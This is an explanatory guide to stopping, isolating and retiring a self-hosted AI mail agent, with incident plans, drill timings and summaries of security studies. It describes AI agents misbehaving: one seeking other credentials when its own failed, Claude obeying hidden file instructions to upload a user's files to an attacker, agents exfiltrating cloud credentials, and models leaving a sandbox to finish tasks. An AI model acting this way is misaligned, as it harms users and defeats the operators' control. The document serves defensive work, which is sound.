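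Cutting the network prevents the agent from leaking data or harming outside accounts. If the agent uses a remote model, it also can't get further decisions from that model, but a command that is already deleting local files will finish. Dana can stop the model proxy to cut the assistant off from the model, and run `systemctl set-property --runtime mailagent.service IPAddressDeny=any` to block its other connections. This is safer than disconnecting a distant server completely, which could lock her out too.

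A full stop is certain to end local activity, but it loses any data the processes held only in memory. Destroying the host makes sense when an attacker may have had root access, because Dana could no longer trust the machine's own commands. She should copy the disk first, as METR did. Destroying the host doesn't cancel credentials or jobs elsewhere, and some cloud setups automatically create a replacement server.

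### Whether to stop or revoke first

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* recommends stopping the gateway first, then closing its network access and limiting who can message it. After that, the operator replaces the credentials, looks through the logs and settings, and collects evidence for a report.

Stopping the agent before revoking its credentials is the better default when the agent itself is doing the damage. Suppose Dana needs ten seconds to stop the assistant and five minutes to revoke its three credentials. Stopping it first gives anyone who may have stolen the credentials ten extra seconds, whereas revoking first may let the assistant keep working for up to five more minutes, and longer on services where revocation takes effect after a delay.

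A running agent whose credentials stop working may also look for others, as the one at PocketOS did after a credential mismatch.

Dana should revoke the agent's credentials before stopping it if she can't reach the host, or if she suspects that someone has copied a credential and is using it elsewhere, because stopping the agent wouldn't end that use. If a colleague is available, one of them can stop the agent while the other revokes the credentials. She shouldn't give the agent new credentials until she knows what went wrong, because anyone who took the old ones might take the new ones too.

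OpenClaw's order puts collecting evidence last, when some of it may already be gone. By default, the gateway writes its log to `/tmp/openclaw`. Under Dana's unit, systemd deletes the contents of the service's private `/tmp` when the service stops, so stopping it first would destroy the log needed later. Dana can set OpenClaw's `logging.file` to a path in `/var/lib/mailagent`, or copy the private folder while the service is frozen.

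The following script, saved as `/usr/local/sbin/stop-mailagent`, does the second of these. It assumes that the proxy's service is called `modelproxy`:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
systemctl freeze mailagent || systemctl stop mailagent
systemctl stop modelproxy
d=/root/incident-$(date -u +%Y%m%dT%H%M%SZ)
mkdir -m 0700 "$d"
cp -a /var/lib/mailagent /tmp/systemd-private-*-mailagent.service-* "$d"
journalctl -u mailagent > "$d/journal.txt"
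systemctl stop mailagent
systemctl mask mailagent
pgrep -a -u mailagent
```

If the host can't freeze the service, the script stops it immediately, and the temporary files are lost. The script stops the proxy before thawing the assistant, so the model can't direct any actions during the last ten seconds. If the final command prints nothing, no process is left under the account.

Without these copies, Dana might know that the assistant leaked a file but not which email led to it. She should keep the assistant's memory for the investigation too, but not load it into the repaired service, since it may contain the instruction that caused the problem. The copies may contain credentials and customers' messages, so she has to protect them as carefully as the originals.

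### A stop route the agent can't change

Yue could reach her agent from her phone only through the agent's own chat. A separate route would have let her stop it from wherever she was.

Dana can keep an SSH key on her phone that can only be used to run `stop-mailagent`. She sets this restriction in OpenSSH with a `command=` option beside the key in the host's list of accepted keys. The key logs in to a separate, limited account, and a sudo rule lets that account run only this script as root. Since the script takes no input, someone who steals the phone could use the key to stop the assistant but do nothing else. She can therefore give a colleague a similar key without making them an administrator.

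Root has to own the script, the sudo rule and the list of keys, just as it owns the service definition. Otherwise the assistant could disable the stop command, and Dana would find out only when she needed it. The stop command also shouldn't pass through the gateway or the model provider, because either may be unavailable or part of the problem.

She needs a second way to stop the assistant in case the server doesn't respond. This is usually the hosting company's control panel, where she can switch the server off. Password resets for the control panel shouldn't go to the team mailbox, because the assistant reads that mailbox and someone who had taken control of the assistant could use a reset message to lock her out.

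Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. This requirement is now due to apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### Half-finished work

A stop can interrupt the assistant between two related steps. Suppose it writes a report about an email and then records the email as done. If Dana stops it in between, it will write the report again after a restart. If it records the email first and is stopped before writing the report, it will never write it. The first order is safer because a duplicate report is easy to notice and delete. The assistant should also write each report under a temporary name and rename it when it is complete, so that nobody mistakes a partial report for a finished one.

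Repeating a payment is much worse than repeating a report. Many payment services accept a unique reference with each request and ignore a second request with the same reference. An agent that makes payments should save the reference to disk before it sends the request, so that it can reuse it after an interruption.

A longer grace period before shutdown gives an agent more time to finish cleanly, which suits routine maintenance, but in an emergency the operator usually doesn't want the agent to finish what it is doing. OpenClaw's gateway lets current work continue for a grace period, then cancels whatever is still running. An ordinary stop doesn't schedule the cancelled work to resume later, so the operator has to look for unfinished tasks before restarting.

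### Retiring an agent for good

Other people and programs may depend on an agent's work without its operator knowing. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* gives the example of an agent that updates a customer record and a renewal system that reads the record every Monday. After someone deletes the agent, the renewal system keeps running without an error and sends quotes based on old data.

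In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends finding such dependencies by reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity and mapping which people and systems use it. He also advises deactivating the agent before removing it, so that the team can bring it back quickly. A 60-day review can miss a job that runs quarterly or yearly, so Dana could keep the mailbox assistant masked for at least three months and ask everyone who can read the reports folder whether they use it.

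She shouldn't leave its credentials active during that time. An unused key can still be stolen, and issuing a new one takes only minutes if somebody turns out to need the assistant. When she revokes the credentials, she should also look for settings that make one cloud service trust another's logins, as Will Pocknell of Insight, another technology company, advises. Those settings can remain after the agent's own keys are gone.

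Sources disagree about what to keep after an agent is shut down. Pocknell describes a clean-up that leaves no trace of the agent, while Bourgault would archive its prompts and other instructions. Help Net Security's article also recommends keeping evidence for individual decisions. If an agent helped decide who could get a loan, a rejected applicant's lawyer might ask for the reasons two years later. The answer depends on the model, prompt, data and policy in use when the decision was made, which a copy of the final settings wouldn't show.

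The operator can address both concerns by removing all of the agent's access and keeping records of its decisions somewhere the agent never controlled. How long to keep the records depends on what the agent decided and whose data they contain. The mailbox assistant only summarises email, so Dana has little reason to keep its transcripts for years.

The article's author works with Sprinto, which sells software for managing this process, but one of the checks it suggests needs no special product. The operator records when they disabled the agent's identity and when anything last used it. If the last use came after the operator disabled the identity, something is still running or someone else has a credential.

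Finally, Dana can remove the service file and the `mailagent` account. Linux may later give the account's user ID to a new user, who would then own any files the assistant left behind. She should find those files with `find / -user mailagent` before deleting the account, and delete them or assign them to someone else.

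## How do you test the shutdown and revocation plan?

An operator tests the plan by stopping the agent service, revoking a harmless credential, and trying that credential until the provider refuses it. An untested plan may name a command that no longer works or a person who has left the company. AWS's *Run TableTop exercises & simulations* compares such a plan to a backup that nobody has tried to restore.

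### How untested plans fail

The people responding to an incident may not know about every credential. Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* (2026) describes an attack on Trivy, a widely used program that checks software for known flaws. Attackers took an access token from the project in late February 2026. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers, who still had working credentials, published a malicious version of Trivy.

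The right person may also be unreachable. Google has caused failures in its own systems as an exercise since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes one exercise, a simulated earthquake that cut off the company's headquarters. The system for tracking approvals moved to another site as planned, but all the approvers were at headquarters, and only they could change the list of approvers. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. The next time, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the line held only 40.

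Revoking a credential can break a system that still needs it. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers were replacing the credentials for its R2 storage service when they installed the new ones in a development copy by mistake. At 20:37 they deleted the old ones, which the live service was still using. The first effects appeared at 21:38, so a check a few minutes after the deletion would have found nothing wrong. For 67 minutes, every attempt to write to R2 failed, along with about 35 per cent of reads. A key that two programs share carries the same risk. If a colleague's spreadsheet uses the mailbox assistant's model key, the spreadsheet will stop working when Dana revokes the key.

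Finally, a command can report success while access continues, as when an issuer returns a success code for a mistyped token. Similarly, changing a password that OpenClaw's gateway reads from its environment doesn't update the running process, so OpenClaw tells operators to restart the gateway after the change.

### A one-page plan for the mailbox assistant

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, says that most incident policies state who may disconnect or shut down equipment. It also suggests writing procedures as playbooks, which list the actions to take in a particular situation.

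In Dana's plan, three people may trigger a shutdown without asking anyone: Dana, Ben the mail administrator, and the office manager. Each has a phone key that runs the stop script. Anyone who reads the reports can raise the alarm by phoning one of them.

| Step | Command or page | Expected result | Time limit after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the assistant | The phone key, or `sudo /usr/local/sbin/stop-mailagent` on the host; if neither works, the hosting company's control panel | The script lists no remaining process, or the panel shows that the server is off | 5 minutes |
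| 2. Withdraw the mail fetcher's permission | The mail provider's account page, under connected apps | The fetcher is no longer in the list | 10 minutes |
| 3. Revoke the model key | The model provider's console, under API keys | The key is gone or marked as revoked | 15 minutes |
| 4. Try the old credentials | The request loop used to measure revocation delay, once for each credential | Every service refuses | 20 minutes, or 75 if mail access tokens last until they expire |
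| 5. Look for new access | Each service's list of apps, keys, administrators and forwarding rules | Nothing that the team can't explain | 60 minutes |
| 6. Tell the people who use the reports | Phone or chat, not the team mailbox | They know that the reports have stopped | 60 minutes |

The page has two notes below the table. If a log shows someone using a credential from another computer, steps 2 and 3 come before step 1. If two people are available, one stops the assistant while the other revokes the credentials. Dana, Ben and the office manager each keep a paper copy of the page, since the host may be off when they need it.

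Writing the plan also shows that the stop script stops the assistant and the model proxy but leaves the mail fetcher running. Dana adds `systemctl stop mailfetcher` just before the script's last line. If this command came earlier, the assistant could use the small helper service to start the fetcher again.

The plan has no step for issuing new credentials, because that has to wait until somebody knows the cause. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) says that replacing Trivy's credentials took a few days, and that the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new ones as they appeared. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* therefore recommends revoking everything at once before issuing any replacements. In a routine replacement, the operator instead installs the new credential, checks that the live service is using it, and only then revokes the old one.

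### How OpenClaw's published steps compare

OpenClaw groups its steps as contain, rotate, audit and, last, collect evidence. The *Agent Incident Runbook*, a practitioner's guide from solomonneas.dev for agents on a single host, instead puts preserving evidence right after freezing the agent, as Dana's stop script does. The runbook warns that people sometimes delete the only transcript that explains what happened.

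OpenClaw's incident steps also don't include trying the old credentials. An older edition of OpenClaw's security guide has a separate checklist for changing the gateway's password or token, and the last step is to verify that the old one no longer connects. Operators can add that check to the incident steps and repeat it for every outside service.

Dana's plan doesn't include OpenClaw's limits on network access and messages, or its later step of running `openclaw security audit --deep` until it reports no critical problems. Dana doesn't need these steps because the mailbox assistant takes no orders by chat, but anyone who runs OpenClaw should keep them.

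OpenClaw's page has no names or time limits because these depend on each operator's staff and how fast its providers are. The operator has to supply both.

### A drill with invented timings

AWS's *SEC10-BP07 Run simulations* suggests starting with a tabletop exercise, where participants talk through an incident, generally without using the real tools. Half an hour is enough for Dana's team to check whether everyone has the plan and can log in to the pages it names, and the live drill comes next.

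Dana registers a second app called `drill` with the mail provider. The app gets the same kind of access token as the mail fetcher, but its token can only read an empty test mailbox. Ben plays the thief and picks a time during the week without telling her. The times below are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Ben puts the test token in a file in `/srv/agent`, as if the assistant had leaked it in a report, and starts the request loop on his laptop |
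| 10:06:00 | A script that searches new reports for text shaped like a key sends an alert to Dana's phone |
| 10:08:00 | Dana has read the file and runs the stop script |
| 10:08:20 | The script finishes and lists no remaining process |
| 10:13:00 | Dana finds the right page and withdraws the `drill` app's permission |
| 10:13:30 | The provider accepts the token for the last time |

The detection time is 6 minutes. The stop time, from the alert to the end of the last process, is 2 minutes 20 seconds, and the revocation delay is 30 seconds. In a real leak, the assistant could have done damage for 8 minutes 20 seconds, and the thief's copy of the token would have worked for 13 minutes 30 seconds.

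The next table changes one step at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| What goes slowly | How long the stolen token works |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as in the drill | 13 min 30 s |
| The stop script takes 90 seconds instead of 20 | 14 min 40 s |
| Dana needs 45 minutes to get into the account page | 53 min 50 s |
| The provider can't revoke the token, which has an hour left | 1 h 13 min |
| The alert reaches Dana after 90 minutes instead of 6 | 1 h 37 min 30 s |

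Dana would save more time by putting a direct link to the account page in the plan and making sure her phone can confirm the login than by speeding up the script, which would save only seconds. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* likewise recommends giving responders the access they need before an incident, and advises against using the unrestricted root account to respond.

Google's exercises bar key people from taking part, and Dana can do the same by being unreachable during the next drill. If Ben can't find the model provider's console without her, they need to add its location to the plan.

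Dana can't learn from revoking a test token whether revoking her real credentials would cause trouble. Nobody else depends on the test token, and it's on the list because she has just made it. Her real model key and refresh token expire after 30 days, so she can test the plan each time she replaces one. She can install the new credential, confirm that it works, revoke the old one by following the plan, and keep trying the old one until the provider refuses it. She should then watch for failures for at least two hours, given how long Cloudflare's took to appear.

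### Proof that access has ended

At the end of a drill or a real incident, Dana collects five proofs:

| Proof | How to get it | What could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| No process remains under the dedicated account | `pgrep -a -u mailagent` prints nothing | Processes under other accounts or on other machines |
| No scheduled job remains | The timer and cron lists, plus `atq` for one-off jobs, show nothing for the assistant | Jobs that outside services will run |
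| Every service refuses the old tokens | Each old credential gets a refusal while a valid one works | An outage or a wrong address, which also makes requests fail |
| There are no unexplained new grants | Each service's apps, keys, administrators and forwarding rules match a list saved earlier | A list that someone saved after the break-in |
| The service restarts cleanly from a known configuration | The hashes match the approved list, and a test email produces one correct report | Hostile text in an unread email or the assistant's memory |

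The third proof takes the most care. Dana shouldn't erase the old credentials from the host until she has finished testing them. Response code 429 (too many requests) indicates a usage limit, and the key is still valid. If the provider accepts a token only from the host's network address, Dana has to run the test from the host, because the provider would refuse even a valid token from Ben's laptop.

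The list of grants is useful only if Dana makes it in advance. She can save one after each successful drill and keep it with her credential list, away from the host.

### How often to repeat the drill

NIST rates finding improvements through tests and exercises as a high priority for incident response, but it doesn't say how often to run them. It recommends updating plans periodically and whenever they need a significant improvement. For the mailbox assistant, a full drill twice a year is reasonable, with an extra drill whenever a provider, the host or one of the three people changes. The monthly credential replacement tests revocation between drills.

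Drills can also cause damage. *Weathering the Unexpected* reports that Google's exercises have caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. Google requires a technical review of each test and a plan to undo it, and it exempts services it already knows would fail. Testing on a separate copy of the system is safer, but the copy may have different settings from the real one. Stopping the mailbox assistant for an hour only delays some reports, so Dana can test on the real service.

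Revoking credentials for many users at once can do far more harm. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes an incident in February 2017 in which unavailable OAuth tokens logged millions of people out. Google took about 12 hours to recover fully. An operator whose agents hold tokens for many customers should first revoke only a test customer's tokens.

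### Automatic triggers

A program can stop the agent without waiting for anyone to read an alert. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026), Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at a US bank regulator, recalls that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million within 45 minutes in August 2012 after accidentally reactivating an old program. He says most institutions that use AI have never defined what counts as abnormal behaviour, so they wouldn't know when to stop the AI.

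Dana could define a few warning signs: model spending above half the daily cap, a changed hash in the protected configuration, or text that looks like a key in a report. The program that checks for them has to run under another account so that the assistant can't disable it.

Whether to let the program act alone depends on the cost of false alarms. Suppose a real incident happens once every five years and costs an extra $20,000 if it runs all night. An automatic stop would save about $4,000 a year. If the trigger also fires wrongly once a month, the automatic stop is worth having as long as each false alarm costs less than about $333. A false alarm might take $50 of Dana's time on the mailbox assistant, but could easily cost $1,000 in lost sales on an agent that takes customers' orders. These figures are invented too, and an operator can rarely estimate the chance of an incident well. The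 cost of a false alarm is easier to find out, because a drill interrupts the service in the same way.

Strangers can set off a trigger on purpose. If someone emails the team a string that looks like a key and the assistant quotes it in a report, the search script will raise a false alarm.

Meghji recommends several levels of response: slow the system down, restrict what it can do, require a person's approval, and only then stop it. He warns that taking an AI system offline in the middle of payments or fraud checks, with nothing to replace it, is itself an incident. Dana's trigger could freeze the assistant and alert her. She would then decide whether to thaw it or carry out the rest of the plan, so a false alarm at night would delay the assistant's work by only a few hours.

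### How many organisations test their plans

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, surveyed more than 3,400 of them for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. ISACA's *The AI security gap* (2026) reports that only 12 per cent said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39 per cent didn't know whether such a process existed.

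In the poll reported in ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), 56 per cent of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident, and 32 per cent believed they could do it within an hour. In the European results, which ISACA (2026) released early, 59 per cent didn't know and 21 per cent said half an hour or less.

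ISACA sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits if organisations look unprepared. Its respondents answered about AI systems in general, and some of those who didn't know may work in another department. Still, their jobs involve auditing or securing technology, and an organisation that had recently rehearsed a shutdown would probably have told many of them.

The other surveys are smaller, and their headlines are easy to misread. American Banker's 72 per cent comes from a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. It asked 230 US bankers where their bank was least prepared for AI risks. Only 34 per cent chose kill switches. The other 38 per cent in the headline figure chose reporting AI failures to regulators. Even a bank that is least prepared on kill switches may have some way to stop its models.

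Kiteworks, which sells data security software, reports in *Your AI Agent Will Eventually Misbehave. Can You Stop It?* that 60 per cent of organisations can't terminate a misbehaving agent. *The 35% Problem* (Wondrasek, 2026) gives the sample for that figure as 225 security leaders. It also cites a figure of 35 per cent from the AI company Writer, but notes that Writer's method is unverified. The two percentages are too far apart to give a reliable estimate of how many organisations couldn't stop an agent. Both also rest on what people said about their controls, and a drill can produce a different result.

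## How much do these limits protect, and what do they cost?

In laboratory tests, limits enforced outside the model stopped most direct attacks on an agent's code, settings and stored keys. They were much less effective against misuse of access that the agent needed for its work. The effect on agents' performance depended heavily on the design. Some agents worked about as well as before, while others made fewer than half as many correct tool calls. Most of these tests are small, and several of the best-known figures come from a company that makes agents.

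### OpenClaw with and without isolation

NVIDIA's NemoClaw is OpenClaw running inside a sandbox, so comparing the two gives a rough measure of what isolation adds. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 attacks on both. It also tests IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite of OpenClaw, and Nanobot, which is designed to have as little code as possible.

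Each agent had its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset before every attack. The attacker was either someone with permission to message the agent or someone who had written a malicious skill. A monitor in the kernel recorded whether the attack reached its goal, so the researchers didn't have to rely on what the agent reported. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. All four agents used the same model, Qwen3.5-122B, with recommended settings wherever possible.

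| What the attacks aimed at | Attacks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, through injected commands or downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 |
| Other users, other skills and the agent's memory | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| The agent's code, prompt, settings and stored secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
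| Logs and security audits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| All successful attacks | 16 | 16 | 11 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 |

Where a cell contains "of", the remaining attacks in that group didn't apply to that agent.

NemoClaw stopped five attacks that worked on plain OpenClaw: rewriting the agent's code, changing its configuration, listing its environment variables, taking stored credentials, and fetching an arbitrary web page. The other 11 still worked, mostly because they didn't have to leave the sandbox. A malicious skill could alter the agent's memory or read another skill's data, since NemoClaw isolates the agent as a whole but doesn't separate its parts. Two attacks worked on all four agents: reading another user's conversations and making the agent message people it had no reason to contact.

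The mailbox assistant avoids several of these attacks because its job is narrow. It accepts no instructions by chat and has no credential for sending messages, and Dana has no reason to install skills written by other people.

The comparison doesn't show which part of NemoClaw helped, because NemoClaw adds a sandbox, a network filter and a locked configuration together. Pirch and colleagues also reached NemoClaw through a different chat service than OpenClaw, and they didn't test OpenClaw with its own optional sandbox turned on. One success in three tries shows that an attack is possible, but three tries are too few to estimate how often it would work.

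### What the model and an approval layer can do alone

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested how well OpenClaw resists attacks when it relies mainly on the model's judgement. They gave it 47 hostile tasks with each of six models, then repeated the tests with an extra layer that checks every tool call, blocks the most dangerous and holds other risky ones for a person's approval.

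| Model | Attacks blocked without the layer | Attacks blocked with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The choice of model mattered much more than the layer, which blocked between one and eight additional attacks. The right-hand column shows what the layer caught, but a person might still have approved some of it. Shan and colleagues leave tests with real approvers to later work.

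The paper's headline figure is an average defence rate of 17 per cent against "sandbox escape", but the sandbox was just a folder where the agent was supposed to work. In the tests without the layer, nothing blocked shell commands from reaching files outside that folder. The figure therefore shows that models rarely refuse to open a file in the wrong place, partly because such a request looks ordinary. It doesn't show how often an agent could break out of a sandbox enforced by the kernel, which Shan and colleagues recommend because the models did so badly without one.

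*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a review of such studies, describes an audit by Chen and colleagues with 34 test cases. OpenClaw passed 58.9 per cent overall. It passed every test for invented tools or information, 57 per cent of those for prompt injection, and none of those for misunderstanding what the user wanted. The last result matters to operators because this kind of failure can happen without an attacker. The review concludes that no single defence based on training, detection or prompts is enough.

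The software around the model also affects the risk. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 attack cases on six related agents. With the model Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread to other machines succeeded 8.33 per cent of the time on OpenClaw and 66.67 per cent on KimiClaw, a service built on OpenClaw. They attribute the difference to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and more permissive settings. But the 13 attack categories have only about 16 cases each on average, so a few results can change a percentage considerably.

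### Mandatory access control and lost work

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that programs and ordinary users can't override. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply this idea to an agent's tool calls. Their program, SEAgent, works in three steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the operator labels each tool and data source. The labels describe how far to trust its content and how sensitive its actions are.
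2. While the agent works, SEAgent records which sources and tools came before each new call.
3. If that sequence matches a forbidden pattern, such as text from an unchecked web page leading to a command that unlocks a door, SEAgent blocks the call.

The researchers tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. The attacks succeeded 39.14 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On a second benchmark, attacks succeeded between 7.19 and 80 per cent of the time against the unprotected agent, depending on the attack, and again never against SEAgent.

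Ji and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and had people correct the labels, so an operator with hastily chosen labels might do worse. A program that refused every tool call would also score zero, which makes the cost in useful work just as important. They measured this on API-Bank, a separate benchmark without attacks, as the share of tool calls that matched the expected answer:

| Tools the task needed | No protection | SEAgent | IsolateGPT |
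|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 53.95% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 37.32% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 37.25% |

IsolateGPT is an earlier defence that gives each tool its own isolated model. It protected the agent almost as well as SEAgent on AgentDojo, where 0.82 per cent of attacks succeeded, but it lost far more correct calls. It also wrongly flagged up to 18.31 per cent of harmless tasks as attacks, depending on how many tools the tasks needed.

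SEAgent raised only two false alarms in this test. In both, the agent read Wikipedia, which was labelled untrusted, then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but that would also let through hostile text added to an article. The problem is worse for an agent that answers strangers' email, because everything it acts on is untrusted, so almost every reply could set off an alarm under the same rule.

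A second version of the test enabled SEAgent's memory component, which chooses what the agent recalls from earlier conversations. The average share of correct calls fell from 72.97 to 68.29 per cent, and for tasks that needed two tools it fell from 74.39 to 50 per cent. In two further tests with teams of agents, SEAgent met more goals overall than an unprotected system. But the researchers enforced no rules in those tests, so the results don't show how much the rules reduce performance.

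Santos-Grueiro's tests of permissions that end with a subtask also found a moderate loss of completed work.

### Fewer prompts, and the cost of a virtual machine

A sandbox can also save work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent. The figure comes from use inside the company, and Anthropic doesn't say how many users there were or how it counted prompts. Some reduction is almost certain, because Claude Code stops asking about commands that stay within the sandbox. The figure doesn't measure how many tasks the agent finished or how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

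An agent that works at night benefits most, because a firm boundary lets it finish jobs that would otherwise wait for approval.

Stronger isolation also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine and kept the agent's code execution inside it.

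The virtual machine also kept customers' security software from monitoring the agent. The software could detect that the virtual machine was running, but not what happened inside it. Administrators can now retrieve logs of events after they happen, but Anthropic admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. An operator who isolates an agent this way also has to set up monitoring inside the virtual machine.

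None of these studies tests the simplest measures, such as a dedicated account or root-owned settings, on their own. These measures add little work for the computer, so their main drawback is likely to be the time they take the operator. Dana has to set up the account, test the service file and apply configuration changes by hand. If a limit blocks something the assistant needs, she also has to diagnose the problem.

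### What gets past the limits

An agent can do harm with access it legitimately has. A coding agent allowed to edit a project can add a harmful line of code, as Anthropic warns in its documentation. The sandbox confines the agent while it writes the line, but the line may later run on a developer's machine with the developer's permissions. A false report from the mailbox assistant can also do harm if a colleague acts on it. Dana can limit such damage only by having people or separate software check important results.

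Allowed network routes are another gap. Cowork's network filter let the agent contact Anthropic's servers because the agent couldn't work without them. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's workspace could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its list of permitted destinations.

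Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. Dana's model proxy should remove any key from incoming requests, as OpenShell's router does. Otherwise the assistant could use her approved route to send email to a stranger's account at the same provider.

The third gap is a flaw in the software that enforces the limits. Dana's account permissions, mounts and privilege settings depend on the same Linux kernel, so one serious kernel flaw could defeat them all. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which puts another barrier between the agent and the host. In Anthropic's experience, the established isolation software has been dependable, but the custom proxy failed.

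A boundary can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In one case, Claude Code loaded the project's settings at startup, and a hook in those settings ran before the trust prompt appeared. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before loading or running a project's configuration.

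Anthropic reported in 2026 that some of its models had left a sandbox to complete a task, so a sandbox shouldn't be the only barrier. Sandboxes can also be hard to judge before use. Willison (2026) complains that their makers rarely document them thoroughly, although he praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

### Would a virtual machine, approvals or a better model be enough?

The other measures still seem necessary when an agent runs in a virtual machine. Anthropic recommends several overlapping defences, and the upload through Cowork's approved route happened even though the virtual machine worked as intended. Anthropic does say that a tight boundary lets operators relax their supervision, and it offers a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended without approvals.

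If Dana rented a server for the mailbox assistant alone, her home directory and salary file would not be on it, so several lines in her service file would matter less. But the server would still hold the mailbox tokens, the model key and the assistant's settings, so she would still need separate accounts, protected configuration and a way to revoke the credentials.

Approval prompts have stronger support. Shan and colleagues propose them as an additional defence, and Claude Code originally relied on them for file changes, commands and network access. Anthropic later found that users approved about 93 per cent of requests, and says that people pay less attention as requests increase. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may have been harmless, but it does mean that any dangerous request comes among many that users should approve.

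*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* describes growing agreement among researchers on requiring approval only for irreversible actions, alongside sandboxing and separated privileges. This approach suits an always-on agent better than a prompt for every command, and it resembles Dana's practice of approving only configuration changes.

Shan and colleagues' results also give some support to relying on better models, because Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 83 per cent of attacks before they added any layer. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 does better on a different benchmark. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 per cent when they could adapt over 100 attempts. The higher rate is relevant to the mailbox assistant because anyone with the team's address can send it 100 emails.

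Good behaviour also depends on the model detecting that something is wrong. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude read a file of cloud credentials and sent it to an outside address. The instructions came from the user, so there was no third-party text for the model to flag as suspicious. A limit on network or file access would have stopped the transfer.

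Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as completely untrusted. They repeated their IronClaw attacks with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and most still worked, although some needed different wording and one failed on GPT-5.5. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise write that it may be impossible to build provable defences on a component that behaves unpredictably.

A better model is still worth having because it can reduce harm inside the boundary, where the other limits don't help. File permissions, for instance, can't block a false report while allowing an accurate one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions before they run, catches about 83 per cent of those that exceed what the user asked for. The other limits then have to contain the remaining actions, roughly one in six.

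### Can a limited agent still be useful?

Christodorescu and colleagues see a conflict between giving an agent more access to improve its performance and limiting it to what the task requires. Shan and colleagues argue that coding agents need broad access to be useful. In Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, for example, code runs in a temporary container on the company's servers. This keeps possible damage small, but Claude can't work on files on the user's computer or keep a workspace between sessions.

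This objection applies much more to a general assistant than to the mailbox assistant, which can do its whole job with one mailbox and one folder. Tight limits will make an agent less useful to someone who wants it to book travel, pay bills and reorganise documents. That person could divide the work among several agents with different accounts and credentials, but would have more to maintain, and some jobs need information from more than one agent.

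Limits can also make it reasonable to give an agent more work. Anthropic argues that operators can accept more capable agents when they can limit the damage those agents could do. In its example, an operator can deploy an agent that can only read a database far more widely than one that can change it. Anthropic sells such agents, so it has an interest in the argument. But Dana would also have good reason not to let the assistant run overnight if it could delete the mailbox.

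### Where official advice agrees

Government advice in several countries supports least privilege for agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent, and the country's Cyber Security Agency says each agent should have its own set of privileges. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also recommends least privilege and says agents shouldn't run with administrator rights.

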